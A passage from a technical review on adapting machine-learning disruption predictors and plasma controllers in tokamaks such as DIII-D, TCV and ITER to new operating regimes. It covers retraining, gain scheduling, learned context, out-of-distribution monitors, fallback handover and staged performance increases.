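A correct alarm triggers mitigation, which cuts the disruption's precursor short. Under the rules of Ai and colleagues, that discharge therefore adds only its safe phase to the training set, and new precursors come only from missed disruptions and late alarms. The EAST replay had 21 late alarms because nearly half its discharges were disruptive. On a machine with a disruption rate of 1%, the same predictor would collect about one such example per 1,000 discharges, and the procedure might drop each example as out of date before the next one arrived.

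False alarms are no easier to learn from, because operators cannot always recognise one afterwards, as Murari and colleagues point out. HL-3's gentler response partly solves this problem. The plasma that disrupted at 0.9 million amperes confirmed that the alarm had been right, and did much less harm than a disruption at full current would have.

A moving threshold can rise along with the error and miss a gradual drift toward danger. Suppose the mean reconstruction error starts at 0.5 and rises by 40% with each discharge, while the readings within each discharge stay steady. Every first reading then falls within 50% of the previous mean, so the method classifies the conditions as familiar and sets the threshold at twice that mean. The error passes the original threshold of 1.0 by the fourth discharge and grows twentyfold by the tenth without triggering an alarm. Retraining can hide the drift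 further, because the network learns to reconstruct each new state as safe. An operator could guard against this by keeping an unchanged copy of the first network for comparison, or by adding a fixed limit on a physical quantity such as ν*β^0.41.

Discarding old training examples helps only while the machine keeps moving to new regimes. JET's training set gained a safe discharge with every alarm, so a memory of ten such discharges would have been fully replaced about every 55 discharges. If operators ran 100 discharges at high performance and then returned to low performance, the training set would probably contain no low-performance examples. E-CAAD would probably raise false alarms, because unfamiliar plasma produces large errors. A classifier such as JET's has no such bias towards false alarms and might miss disruptions instead. Fine-tuning carries a similar risk, since the new weights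 overwrite the old ones. Keeping some examples from every regime in the training set reduces the risk but slows adaptation.

Each update produces a new model, and the previous model's record does not prove that the new one works. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 5% of disruptions, operators would need to test it on 59 disruptions without a miss. At a disruption rate of 1%, that would take about 5,900 discharges, but E-CAAD changes after every discharge. The 85.88% from EAST therefore combines the results of hundreds of successive models, and the last one could be better or worse.

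The false positive rate is much easier to check, because 59 safe discharges without a false alarm would establish the same limit. Operators could run an updated model alongside the old one for that many safe discharges before letting it trigger anything, much as Murari and colleagues ran six voting rules in parallel and acted on only one. Operators could also test each update on archived disruptions, but this would show only whether it still detects failures from regimes the machine has already operated in.

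## Controllers that adapt to the current regime

Designers can update a predictor between discharges, but a controller has to keep working through any regime change that may occur during one. They therefore often prepare the controller for several regimes in advance and let it adjust to the current one.

### Gain scheduling

A gain is the strength of a controller's response to an error, such as the 1.6 in the earlier rule u = −1.6x. The classical way to handle several regimes is gain scheduling, which changes the gains as conditions change. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Gain Scheduling*, a lecture from Lund University, describe the procedure:

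1. Choose scheduling variables, which are measurements that reflect changes in the machine's behaviour. For an aircraft, these might be speed and altitude.
2. Design a controller for each of several operating conditions.
3. During operation, use the settings for the nearest condition or interpolate between neighbouring ones.
4. Check the performance in simulation.

In one of their examples, a controller regulates the concentration of a liquid flowing through a pipe and a mixing tank. Doubling the flow halves both the delay in the pipe and the time the tank takes to respond. The controller therefore takes measurements at intervals inversely proportional to the flow. When time is counted in these intervals instead of seconds, the process behaves the same way at every flow, so one set of gains is enough. Measuring a pendulum's time in units of √(l/g) had the same effect.

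Tokamak operators can also plan the gains over time. *The FreeGSNKE Pulse Design Tool (FPDT)* (2026) simulates the controller that keeps the plasma from drifting up or down in MAST-U, a British tokamak. The user specifies how each gain should vary during the discharge. The controller also multiplies the plasma's displacement by its current, so it responds more strongly at high current. This makes sense because, if the shaping fields rise in proportion to the plasma current, so does the coil current needed to push a displaced plasma back. But the planned gains don't adjust if the plasma unexpectedly drops out of H-mode.

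A schedule can fail even if every entry in it is sound. Bernhardsson and Åström give an example from Shamma and Athans (1991), in which the stiffness of a vibrating system varies between 0.5 and 1.5 times its normal value. The scheduled controller works well at any fixed stiffness. But when the stiffness oscillates at about twice the system's natural frequency, the variation adds energy to the vibration and the system becomes unstable. Designs tested at fixed conditions are reliable only if the conditions change slowly enough.

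Gain scheduling also requires a good design for every regime. A table of settings developed at low performance has no entry for high performance, and using the nearest entry there may make the system unstable. A formula based on physics can provide settings for higher performance, as long as the physics still holds. The work also grows quickly with the number of scheduling variables, since five levels of each of four variables make 625 combinations.

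### Training for many regimes at once

Some regimes are hard to identify from measurements taken at a single moment. Suppose a plasma stores W = 1 megajoule of heat and receives 5 megawatts of heating. It loses heat at the rate W/τ, where τ is the energy confinement time. If τ is 0.1 seconds in L-mode, the plasma loses 10 megawatts and cools. If τ is 0.2 seconds in H-mode, it loses 5 megawatts and its energy stays constant. A controller that receives only the present energy and heating power cannot tell these plasmas apart, although the L-mode plasma needs twice as much heating to keep its energy constant.

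Domain randomisation trains a controller in many simulated versions of the machine, here with different values of τ, so that it learns to work in all of them. If the controller cannot identify which version it is in, its behaviour has to be a compromise, like the gentler rule u = −x when the actuator strength was uncertain. The range of the simulations also limits what it learns to handle.

Latent context can reduce the need to compromise. The controller keeps a running summary of recent measurements and actions, usually as a list of numbers inside a neural network, and uses it as an extra input. In the example, the L-mode plasma loses about 10% of its energy in 20 milliseconds and the H-mode plasma loses none, so two successive readings are enough to estimate τ. The context is called "latent" because the network learns what to store in it, whereas in gain scheduling an engineer chooses the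 variables.

### A learned context for DIII-D

Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, combined both methods to control two plasma profiles, which describe how rotation and electron temperature vary from the core to the edge. They trained the controller entirely on past data and learned simulations:

1. **Learn the dynamics.** They trained 25 recurrent neural networks on about 16,000 DIII-D discharges, each network on a different random resample. From the current measurements and actuator settings, a network predicts the measurements 20 milliseconds later and how uncertain they are. Its memory of the discharge so far consists of 256 numbers.
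2. **Distil the context.** Running all 25 networks during a discharge would be impractical, so they trained one smaller network to reproduce the average of the 25 memories. Its output is the context vector.
3. **Imitate the live measurements.** The dynamics networks learned from smooth profiles reconstructed after each discharge, but a live controller gets faster, noisier estimates. Using matched pairs from about 5,000 discharges, the team trained a converter that turns a smooth profile into a plausible real-time one, including its random errors.
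4. **Train the policy.** Each simulated discharge uses one of the 25 networks, chosen at random, as the machine. The policy receives the converted measurements, the target profile and the context vector. It then adjusts the gas supply, the microwave heating, and the power of two sets of neutral beams, which inject fast atoms that heat the plasma and make it rotate.

The team trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that discourages large policy changes in a single update. The reward penalises tracking errors, especially persistent ones, and changes in normalised beta. The team calculated the reward from the smooth profiles, so noise in the converted measurements does not distort it.

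Choosing a different network for each simulated discharge is a form of domain randomisation, but all 25 networks learned from the same archive, so they may share its gaps. Their predictions also become less accurate with time. The recurrent model explained an average of 94% of the variation in 27 quantities one step ahead, but only 63% after 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds.

Averaging the memories is questionable because separately trained networks may not store the same information in the same places. The average varied 38 times less than the memories of randomly chosen networks, which suggests that much of their content cancelled out. Sonker and colleagues justify averaging on the grounds that the smaller network could reproduce 64% of the average's variation, compared with 1% for a randomly chosen network's memory.

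### How much the context helped

The team compared five policies on 43 test discharges, simulating the machine first with the recurrent networks and then with a transformer, a different type of neural network. The table lists total rewards, and values closer to zero are better.

| Policy's information | Rotation, recurrent | Rotation, transformer | Temperature, recurrent | Temperature, transformer |
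|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current measurements only | −383 | −372 | −184 | −265 |
| Last ten steps | −375 | −469 | −235 | −342 |
| Memory learned through control | −362 | −441 | −169 | −308 |
| Current measurements and time | −316 | −418 | −177 | −271 |
| Current measurements and context vector | −299 | −345 | −149 | −250 |

The context vector gave the best average score in every column. Memory alone was less useful, perhaps because a policy that trains its memory through control learns only from the reward, while predicting the next measurements gives detailed feedback at every step.

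Compared with using only current measurements, the context improved the scores by 22% for rotation and 19% for temperature in the recurrent simulator, but by only 7% and 6% in the second simulator, a transformer. The improvements in the transformer were 27 and 15 points, and each score has a standard error of 13 to 16 points, so they could be due to chance. The policy may have done better in the recurrent simulator partly because it shared a memory with that simulator's networks. The transformer was also the less accurate simulator, so neither set of scores shows how much the context would help on DIII-D.

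A clock provided most of the benefit for rotation in the recurrent simulator. This fits the team's finding that the context vector clearly separated the ramp-up of the current from the steady phase, but separated confinement modes less well. Some apparent adaptation to a regime may therefore be knowledge of how far the discharge has progressed.

The converter made a larger difference than the context. When the recurrent simulator supplied realistic noisy measurements, training with the converter improved the rotation score from −1,032 to −405 and the temperature score from −353 to −247. This test favoured the converter, because the converter also generated the test measurements. A check on recorded real-time data was more independent. The policy's actions on that data had a correlation of 0.97 with those it chose from converted data.

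Sonker and colleagues also tried planning each action during the discharge by simulating many possible sequences. The best planner scored almost as well on rotation as the trained policy, but it took 42 milliseconds per decision, while the policy takes 0.29. DIII-D's control cycle lasts 20 milliseconds, and measurements take up 8 to 11 of those.

### Live tests and persistent errors

The policies controlled two DIII-D discharges, one for the rotation profile and one for the temperature profile. The typical rotation error was 27 kilometres per second, or 20% of the average target. The policy cut the beam power too far in response to an apparent spike in rotation that was mostly a measurement error, then used microwave heating to bring the rotation back up. The typical temperature error was 0.72 kiloelectronvolts, or 52% of the average target. The temperature was already rising sharply when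 the policy took over, and it stayed too high on average even though the policy reduced the beam power and used no microwave heating.

These tests show that the system can run on the machine. They do not show that the context helps there, because the team had no time to test a policy without it. Sonker and colleagues describe the actuator conditions as challenging and say that actuators and sensors often drop out during experiments, which their training did not simulate.

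An earlier controller from the same group had a similar problem. Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, trained a policy without a context vector on simulations learned from about 18,000 discharges. In those simulations, PPO had the lowest tracking error of 13 algorithms. Several of the others penalise uncertain predictions, which made them too cautious. But the test used the same learned networks PPO had trained in, so it could not show whether the policy was exploiting their errors.

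On DIII-D, the rotation moved in the right direction when the target changed, but a steady error remained. Sonker and colleagues attribute the error to the difference between smooth and real-time profiles, and they also had problems with the beams and microwave sources. The archive included the discharge on which they based the experiment, so the regime was familiar. Recognising it more accurately would not have fixed the problems with the sensors or actuators.

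The later controller was tested on discharges from the same archive as its training data, and its training targets came from past discharges in similar conditions. Some regimes may have been rare, but no regime was deliberately held out for testing.

### From L-mode training to an H-mode plasma

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested a change in regime more directly, using a learned controller for the plasma's shape and position. They trained it in a physics simulator and ran it on DIII-D, where it read the magnetic sensors directly and adjusted 18 coils 4,000 times a second. They varied the starting conditions of each simulation, with core temperatures from 1 to 5 kiloelectronvolts, and added noise to the measurements. They say the controller should be reliable within the range of these variations and can still work outside it, but less precisely.

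One version, trained on an L-mode discharge with only short bursts of 2 megawatts of beam heating, kept control of an H-mode plasma with a continuous 7.5 megawatts, but with larger errors that disappeared when the beams were switched off. Another version, trained on an H-mode discharge, kept the plasma centred at higher heating power than in its reference discharge. However, the coil currents it set were 15% lower in total, and the plasma expanded much closer to the outer wall.

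High pressure was rare in this training because the simulated plasmas, which could start hot, had no external heating and cooled during each run. On DIII-D, errors in shape and position stayed below 2 centimetres at normalised beta up to about 0.5–0.7 and grew as beta rose.

For the next versions, the team used measured temperature and density profiles, scaling them differently for each simulated run and holding them constant during the run. These controllers kept the plasma's shape within 1.5 centimetres of the target and its centre within 1 centimetre, with no visible loss of precision as beta rose within the tested range. The result suggests that developers can improve a controller's performance in a rare regime by simulating that regime more often. But the new controllers also used different reference discharges, more starting states and fewer sensors, so the improvement may not come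 entirely from the change in how pressure was simulated.

Each controller also works with only one wiring arrangement of DIII-D's coils. Operators know the wiring in advance, so they can load the matching controller, as in gain scheduling but with neural networks in place of gains.

### Changed physics in an ITER-scale simulation

A physics simulator can provide examples of an ITER plasma, which archives cannot. Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, trained a policy to control stored energy and the edge safety factor by adjusting the plasma current, beam power and elongation. The policy has no memory and receives only the targets, the two measurements and the actuator settings.

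The policy was trained with one model of how heat escapes from the plasma, then tested without retraining on two others. The tests also changed the density profile, the conditions near the plasma's edge and the share of beam power that the plasma absorbs. The typical error was 3.2% with the original physics, and 5.3% and 4.3% with the two alternatives. These figures come from different sets of targets, so they give only a rough measure of how much accuracy the policy lost.

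The policy could cope without identifying the new physics because it outputs a change to each actuator setting. If the energy stays too low, the policy can keep adding power until the error shrinks. This works as long as each actuator still affects the plasma in the expected direction and has not reached its limit. Even with the original physics, the policy missed 15 of 100 pairs of targets by more than 5%, mostly at high stored energy. In most of these cases, the current and beam power were at their upper limits, which better adaptation could not have raised.

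Feedback can also move the plasma away from its target if a measurement is wrong. When Choi and colleagues made the energy reading 50 megajoules too low, the policy brought the reading back to its target of 270 megajoules, which raised the true energy to about 318 megajoules, 18% too high. They rightly present this as evidence that the policy responds to measurements, but on a real machine the same response could push the plasma towards a limit.

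Training did not include the exact physics of the two test plants, but their responses were apparently similar enough for the policy to work. All three plants are simulations. A training run ended early only if the solver failed or the stored energy left a wide range, so the policy did not learn to avoid disruptions, and the paper does not test whether it would avoid them.

### A plan for TCV with little high-performance data

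The ramp-down plan tested at TCV contained no feedback from the plasma, so it had to be robust before the discharge began. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, first built a simulator from physics equations and neural networks. For the stored energy W, it uses

dW/dt = −W/τ + external heating + heating by the plasma current − radiation

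Neural networks estimate the last two terms. The confinement time τ comes from a fitted formula based on quantities such as current and density, with a separate correction for H-mode. Another network can raise or lower τ by at most 25%.

The equations already describe the balance of energy and particles, so the networks have less to learn. The team trained on 311 discharges, while less structured models had needed thousands. Only five of the 311 came close to the high-performance scenario, and none of those had a complete ramp-down.

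Reinforcement learning then searched for a plan that reduced the current and energy quickly without crossing stability limits. The simulations varied the confinement time, radiation and control errors, and began in L-mode or H-mode with equal probability. The search penalised a plan for crossing a limit only if the chance of doing so exceeded 5%, since avoiding every possible violation would have made the ramp-down too slow.

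One early plan failed because those simulations did not include errors in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall. A small gap error made the vertical instability grow about ten times faster, and the plasma disrupted. After the team added gap errors to the simulations, a later discharge had similar errors but no sudden instability. The plan's robustness thus depended on which errors the team had simulated.

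After several rounds of retraining, the team raised the plasma current from 140 to 170 kiloamperes in a high-pressure plasma near the density limit. They had no ramp-down data from this scenario and predicted the outcome before running the experiment. Both attempts ended safely. In one, the measurements mostly stayed within the predicted range. In the other, the plasma departed further from the predictions when a heating beam failed and a tearing mode appeared, which the simulations had not included.

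The training data did not include the 170-kiloampere scenario, but it did include high-performance discharges at 140 kiloamperes, and most of the low-performance data came from currents above 200 kiloamperes. The test therefore required the model to handle a new combination of mostly familiar conditions. This is still useful because a modest step can matter. In a 2020 campaign at JET, raising the current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the disruption rate from about 20% to 50%.

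Wang and colleagues argue that a model for a new tokamak needs to extrapolate only slightly if operators raise performance gradually and retrain it along the way. Retraining the model and the plan took less than ten hours on one graphics processor. Raising the current from 3 to 15 million amperes would take nine steps of 20% each. The experiment tested only one such step and included only nine discharges, two of them spent fixing a software fault.

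Rea calls the lack of tungsten the work's biggest limitation. TCV has a carbon wall, so its data reveal little about how tungsten impurities would affect a ramp-down. On a machine with a tungsten wall, even a small increase in current could introduce behaviour absent from the model's training data.

### Regimes that look familiar

Conditioning a controller on the current regime cannot supply dynamics that were missing from its training data. It can even hide the gap, because a context learned from old regimes may represent a new regime as a familiar one. Suppose the earlier controller was trained on plasmas without self-heating, with confinement times between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds. It is then used on a plasma that stores 1 megajoule and loses 10 megawatts, so the true confinement time is 0.1 seconds. External heating supplies 7 megawatts and fusion supplies 3, which keeps the stored energy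 steady. The controller accounts only for the external heating, so it takes the losses to be 7 megawatts and infers a confinement time of 1/7, or about 0.14 seconds, which is well within its training range.

To raise the energy by 10%, it therefore raises the external heating by 10%, to 7.7 megawatts. But fusion heating grows roughly with the square of the stored energy, so the energy settles 21% higher. If the controller aimed for a 20% increase, it would apply 8.4 megawatts, and in this simple model the energy would keep rising. A real plasma's confinement worsens as heating rises, which would limit the growth, and feedback would reduce the external power once the energy passed its target. These effects might come too late if the plasma were already close to a stability limit.

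A physics simulator can include self-heating before any machine has produced much of it, as Choi and colleagues' simulator does. The controller can then learn to recognise self-heating, provided the simulated self-heating is close enough to the real thing.

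## Detecting an unfamiliar regime and limiting the damage

A controller that does not detect a new regime keeps issuing commands as it would in a familiar one. Engineers can add a separate monitor that checks whether the model still works as it did in training, and a fallback that takes over when it does not.

### Three ways to monitor a model

One kind of monitor measures how far the current inputs are from the training data. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance D:

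D² = (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the mean of the training inputs and C their covariance matrix. It counts standard deviations while allowing for correlations. In the earlier example of two signals with a correlation of 0.9, a reading of 1.5 on both gives a distance of 1.5, but readings of 1.5 and −1.5 give 6.7, so an alarm set at 3 would flag only the mismatched pair.

The measure becomes less sensitive to a change in any one input as inputs are added. The hybrid predictor of Zhu and colleagues takes 120 numbers. If these were independent and normally distributed, D² would average 120 in familiar conditions, with a standard deviation of about 15. Moving one input four standard deviations from its mean would also add about 15 to D², which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. A developer can avoid this by measuring distance using only a few physically important quantities.

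A second kind of monitor uses an ensemble, a set of models trained on different samples of the data or from different random starting points. The models give similar answers where data are plentiful, but elsewhere each extrapolates differently, so disagreement suggests unfamiliar inputs. However, similar models can all make the same mistake. In Lippi's oscillator, the training movements stayed within 0.3 of the centre, where the cubic term had little visible effect. At 1.1 from the centre, the predictions of linear models fitted to different sets of 150 samples would differ by only about 0.01, but all would be wrong by about 0.19.

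A monitor can also compare each predicted next state with the next sensor measurement. In the oscillator, the prediction error of 0.19 is nearly eight times the noise, so it would be easy to detect. At 0.6 from the centre, the error is only about as large as the noise, so the monitor would give a clear signal only after the state had moved well beyond the training range.

Prediction error can reveal a changed machine even when the inputs look normal. With the rule u = −1.6x and a state of 0.1, a model trained at an actuator strength of b = 0.5 predicts a next state of 0.02. If the strength is now b = 1.5, the state goes to −0.14. But when the state is exactly on target, the command is zero and the actuator's strength makes no difference, so operators may need to disturb a steady machine slightly to find out whether it has changed.

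| Change | Distance from training inputs | Ensemble disagreement | Next-state error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar signals in a new combination | Detects it | Usually detects it | Detects it only if the model predicts badly there |
| A stronger actuator | Detects it once the states become unusual | Usually detects it once the states become unusual | Detects it once the controller acts |
| Safe and dangerous readings swap | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it if the readings evolve as before |
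| A new cause of failure that leaves no trace in the sensors | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it until the failure begins |

Like the distance monitor, the reconstruction-error alarms described earlier respond to unfamiliar inputs. A harmless change can also trigger any of these monitors, because an unfamiliar plasma is not necessarily dangerous.

*A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (Vakhshouri, 2026) tests such alarms on fast learned substitutes for physics codes that calculate the stability of the plasma's edge. The method adds conformal error bars, whose width comes from the model's errors on held-out cases. Bars meant to cover 90% of cases do so only if new cases resemble the held-out ones. On simulated plasmas like JET's, the bars were reliable for familiar plasma shapes but covered too few cases after the shape changed. A few dozen simulations of the new shape corrected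 this, as did sending the cases flagged by the alarm to the physics code. The alarm also flagged tokamaks absent from the training data.

This arrangement works for planning a discharge, when there is time to run the slower code. During a discharge, the fallback has to be ready within milliseconds.

### Handing over in time

A switching test usually waits for several suspicious readings, because a single one may be noise. Suppose a monitor checks the plasma every 20 milliseconds and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If one alarm triggers a handover, a needless one occurs about every two seconds. Requiring three alarms in a row reduces this to about one every five and a half hours, if the false alarms are independent, but it adds 40 milliseconds to the delay before a needed handover.

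Whether the machine can afford that delay depends on how fast the problem grows. A small displacement z₀ of an unstable plasma grows roughly as

z = z₀ · e^(t/τ)

where τ is the time it takes to grow 2.7-fold. With z₀ = 1 millimetre and τ = 5 milliseconds, the displacement reaches 1.5 millimetres after 2 milliseconds, 7.4 after 10 and 55 after 20. After 40 milliseconds the formula gives 3 metres, so the plasma would have hit the wall long before. If τ were 100 milliseconds, the same 40 milliseconds would increase the displacement by only half.

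The handover has to begin while the fallback controller can still recover the plasma. If the control coils can bring the plasma back from at most 10 millimetres, and detection and response together take 10 milliseconds, the monitor has to act before the displacement exceeds 1.35 millimetres. If the growth time τ halves in the new regime, that limit falls to 0.18 millimetres, which may be below the sensor noise. A switching threshold chosen at low performance can therefore trigger the handover far too late at high performance. The growth rate can change by much more than a factor of two, as it did in the failed ramp-down at TCV.

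The fallback must also work in the new regime. For example, the gentler rule u = −x is a sound fallback for u = −1.6x at b = 1.5, but it is unstable above b = 2. Engineers trust simple controllers partly because of their record, but most of that record may also come from low-performance operation. Shutting the plasma down also requires control, and the ramp-down can itself end in a disruption. Injecting gas or a shattered pellet depends less on controlling the plasma, but it ends the discharge and puts some stress on the machine.

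### Withholding an unreliable model

*CausalNav* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a controller that uses a learned model of the machine only when the model's predictions pass a test. The controller simulates a few possible sequences of actions with the model and uses the results to influence a base controller's choices. The test divides the model's squared one-step prediction error by the variance of the states it is predicting. In a task with two possible actions, the simulation results get full weight if this ratio is below 0.35, none if it is above 0.70, and partial weight in between. When the weight is zero, the base controller acts exactly as it would without the model.

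CausalNav was tested on two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, before and after the masses and lengths were changed. On the pendulum task, it withheld the model in all ten training runs. In development tests, forcing it to use the model's plans had lowered the score by 54 points in the original task and 34 in the altered one, or about 3 to 4%.

Zhang and colleagues credit the prediction-error test with this decision. But their design also turns the model off in any task with more than two actions, and their pendulum has five, so the result does not show that the test detected a bad model. The gate's weight is also fixed after 48 updates during training, so it cannot respond to later regime changes. Even on the cart, the advice could only reinforce the base controller's preferred action. CausalNav therefore provides stronger evidence for its exact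 fallback than for its method of deciding when to use it.

### Guarantees for a limited shift

Some methods guarantee a controller's performance in advance, provided the new conditions are close enough to the old ones. They often measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that samples from one distribution must move to turn it into the other.

Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, combine this distance with PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average performance of controllers picked at random from a learned distribution. If the conditions in use lie within a distance ρ of those in training, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

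cost in use ≤ cost in training + Lρ + √(2σ²(KL + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1))

Here n is the number of training samples, L is the most the cost can change per unit of change in the conditions, and σ is an upper bound, in a technical sense, on the spread of the cost in training. KL measures how far learning has moved the distribution of controllers from the one chosen before seeing the data. L, σ² and both costs are averages over the learned distribution.

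With a training cost of 1, L = 2, ρ = 0.1, σ = 0.5, KL = 5, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1 + 0.2 + 0.09 = 1.29. A hundred times as much training data would lower it only to 1.21, because more data from the old regime does not reduce Lρ. A designer can reduce that term by choosing a controller that is less sensitive to disturbances.

If the true distance is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the guarantee of 1.29 no longer applies. The formula then gives 2.09, as long as L is still correct. However, the designer has to choose ρ, and may have no good basis for the choice without data from the new regime.

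A limit on the average cost also allows rare disasters. Moving every disturbance by 0.1 gives the same Wasserstein distance as moving 1% of them by 10. The average cost rises by at most 0.2 in either case, but in the second it could rise by 20 in one run in a hundred and not at all in the rest.

Herceg and Antunes's version for practical use assumes a linear machine whose response to commands stays the same, so only the disturbances can change. A stronger actuator breaks this assumption. With the rule u = −1.6x, raising b from 0.5 to 1.5 has the same effect as adding a disturbance of −1.6x. As the loop becomes unstable, x grows, and this disturbance eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

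*L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) addresses both model errors and random disturbances. It adds an adaptive controller that corrects for the difference between the real machine and its nominal model. At every moment, the method keeps the distribution of the machine's real states within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the distribution the nominal model predicts. These limits form an "ambiguity tube" around the predicted path, and a planner can route the tube away from unsafe states.

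The PAC-Bayes result limits the cost for a given size of shift, whereas L1-DRAC limits how far the machine's states can shift. Even a tight limit on the average distance allows some states to be far from their predicted positions. If that average is at most 0.1, up to one state in five could still be 0.5 or more away. Limiting the root-mean-square distance to 0.1 reduces this to at most one in 25.

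As in other adaptive designs of this type, the width of the tube depends on assumed limits on the model's errors. If the errors in a new regime exceed those limits, the machine may still stay near its predicted path, but it is no longer guaranteed to. Existing tokamak data cannot show whether the errors would stay within such limits in a burning plasma.

### PACMAN's safeguards on DIII-D

A working system shows which of these protections have reached a tokamak. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, describe PACMAN, a framework from Princeton for running several learned models in the machine's control system. It collects measurements, runs the models, lets controllers turn the models' outputs into commands, and then checks the commands before sending them on. The team reported five experiments:

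| Task | What the system adjusted | Time to run the model |
|---|---|---|
| Control plasma pressure and create a heat-insulating layer, using reinforcement learning | Neutral beams and microwave heating | 0.8 ms |
| Predict and avoid tearing modes | Microwave mirrors | 0.6 ms |
| Predict bursts of energy from the plasma's edge | Nothing directly; a separate controller used the prediction | 0.2 ms |
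| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | Neutral beams | 0.65 ms |
| Control density and rotation profiles | Neutral beams, microwave heating and gas | 15 ms |

The whole framework typically takes about 20 milliseconds per cycle, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026). Cycle times range from 2 milliseconds for predicting edge bursts to 50 milliseconds for the reinforcement learning controller.

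In the tearing-mode experiment, the model gave about 200 milliseconds of warning, or ten typical cycles. When the predicted probability passed 10%, the controller redirected one microwave source to the place where the instability would form, and at 20% it redirected another. Steering a mirror takes about 100 milliseconds to affect the plasma, which uses up half the warning. A conventional controller starts later because it can detect a tearing mode only after it has begun.

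PACMAN has several safeguards:

- It checks for faulty measurements, such as a temperature that is not above zero or a reading that is too old. If an essential measurement fails, the models and controllers that need it do not run in that cycle.
- If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same actuator, it sends neither and informs the operators.
- It keeps every command between a preset minimum and maximum. The controller for fast-particle waves also limits how quickly the beam power can change.
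- Some controllers smooth the model's output, so that one bad reading has little effect.

Rothstein and colleagues do not describe a test of whether the measurements resemble the training data. A plasma hotter than any in the archive would pass the checks as long as the sensors worked. The limits on commands would reduce the harm from a bad decision, but each limit covers only one actuator. Beam power within its limit can still damage the wall if the plasma is too thin to absorb it.

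The fallback is also incomplete, because the team acknowledges that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action. They suggest a planned ramp-down as a future default. PACMAN is too slow for vertical instabilities that can cause a disruption in under a millisecond, so faster controllers must handle them.

Its modular design makes models easier to replace when conditions change. Rothstein told gHale (2026), in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, that installing the first model took months, but installing the second took a couple of days. Operators could therefore retrain a model between experiments at successive levels of performance.

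### Raising performance in stages

Operators can make each change of regime smaller by raising performance in steps:

1. Collect data at the current level and update the model.
2. Predict the results at the next level, with a range for each quantity, before running any discharges there.
3. Run a few discharges at that level and compare them with the predictions.
4. Continue if they agree. Otherwise, stop or go back, and correct the model.

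The TCV team followed a similar procedure for a single step. The comparison needs a stopping rule set in advance. Suppose a model gives ranges that should contain 90% of results, and operators stop if at least four of ten discharges fall outside them. If the ranges are correct, the rule stops the programme only 1.3% of the time. If they contain 70% of results, it stops the programme 35% of the time, and if they contain half, 83%. A test of ten discharges will therefore usually detect a badly wrong model but will often miss a moderately wrong one. If none of the ten ends in a disruption, the test also can't show how many disruptions an alarm would miss.

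*The 2024 New Baseline ITER Research Plan* (Yoon, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) describes a staged approach for the whole machine. The first research phase starts with hydrogen plasmas at 3.5 million amperes and goes up to 7.5 million. After deuterium experiments in H-mode, operators will return to hydrogen and raise the current to 15 million amperes in L-mode, in steps of about 2.5 million. They will retune the control and protection systems at each step, because the plasma becomes harder to control as the current rises. The last three steps raise the current by 33%, 25% and 20%, and the magnetic energy by 78%, 56% and 44%.

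During this phase, ITER will have a temporary tungsten wall without water cooling, which can better withstand disruptions. Operators plan to measure the loads from unmitigated disruptions up to the highest current the machine can tolerate. This eases the "irreconcilable paradox" described by Liu and colleagues, because ITER will be able to collect some examples of failure on purpose. The plan applies the disruption-budget idea by scheduling the most informative failures for when they do the least harm. Once the water-cooled wall is in place, unmitigated disruptions must be very rare.

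Those early failures will not include every later danger. An L-mode plasma at 15 million amperes will hold about 60 megajoules of heat, compared with 350 in the full deuterium-tritium plasma. Yoon and colleagues therefore expect the first phase to fully test protection against the current quench, but only partly test protection against the thermal quench. The first phase cannot test protection against runaway electrons that start from tritium decay or from gamma rays emitted by the activated machine.

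Before trying to produce ten times as much fusion power as the external heating supplies, operators will validate their simulations against results from plasmas at 7.5 and 10 million amperes. They will then use the simulations to predict the conditions needed for that goal, along with an equivalent plasma that uses only deuterium. They will try the deuterium plasma first. If they cannot achieve it as predicted, they will correct the simulations and make a new prediction before moving on to deuterium and tritium.

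The deuterium test produces far fewer neutrons but leaves out nearly all the self-heating. In earlier deuterium experiments, ITER's operators plan to imitate self-heating by making part of the external heating respond to the plasma as fusion power would. This can test whether a controller copes with that kind of feedback, but the test is only as accurate as the imitation.

SPARC's first campaign aims for net fusion energy with deuterium and tritium in L-mode, according to the conference poster *Preparing for Disruptions in the SPARC Q>1 Campaign*. Disruptions in this campaign would produce electromagnetic forces similar to those in SPARC's most powerful planned scenario, but less heat. The team will use early commissioning to test its mitigation systems and prediction algorithms. Physics-based algorithms will trigger protective action, and learned alternatives are still in development.

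SPARC's planners choose each pulse to stay as far as possible from the machine's limits. They then simulate it together with the control system to check that the controllers can carry it out, as *Pulse Planning and Simulation for the First Campaign of SPARC* explains. *Feedforward equilibrium trajectory optimization with GSPulse* (2025) found close agreement between a planned SPARC pulse and such a simulation, but both were calculations, so their agreement does not test the physics they share. SPARC's own pulses will test that physics. In October, *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд. ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками* (Antipov, 2026) reported plans for a digital twin, a simulation of the machine updated with its data, which is meant to learn from every pulse and predict the plasma between runs.

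## Road vehicles near the limit of tyre grip

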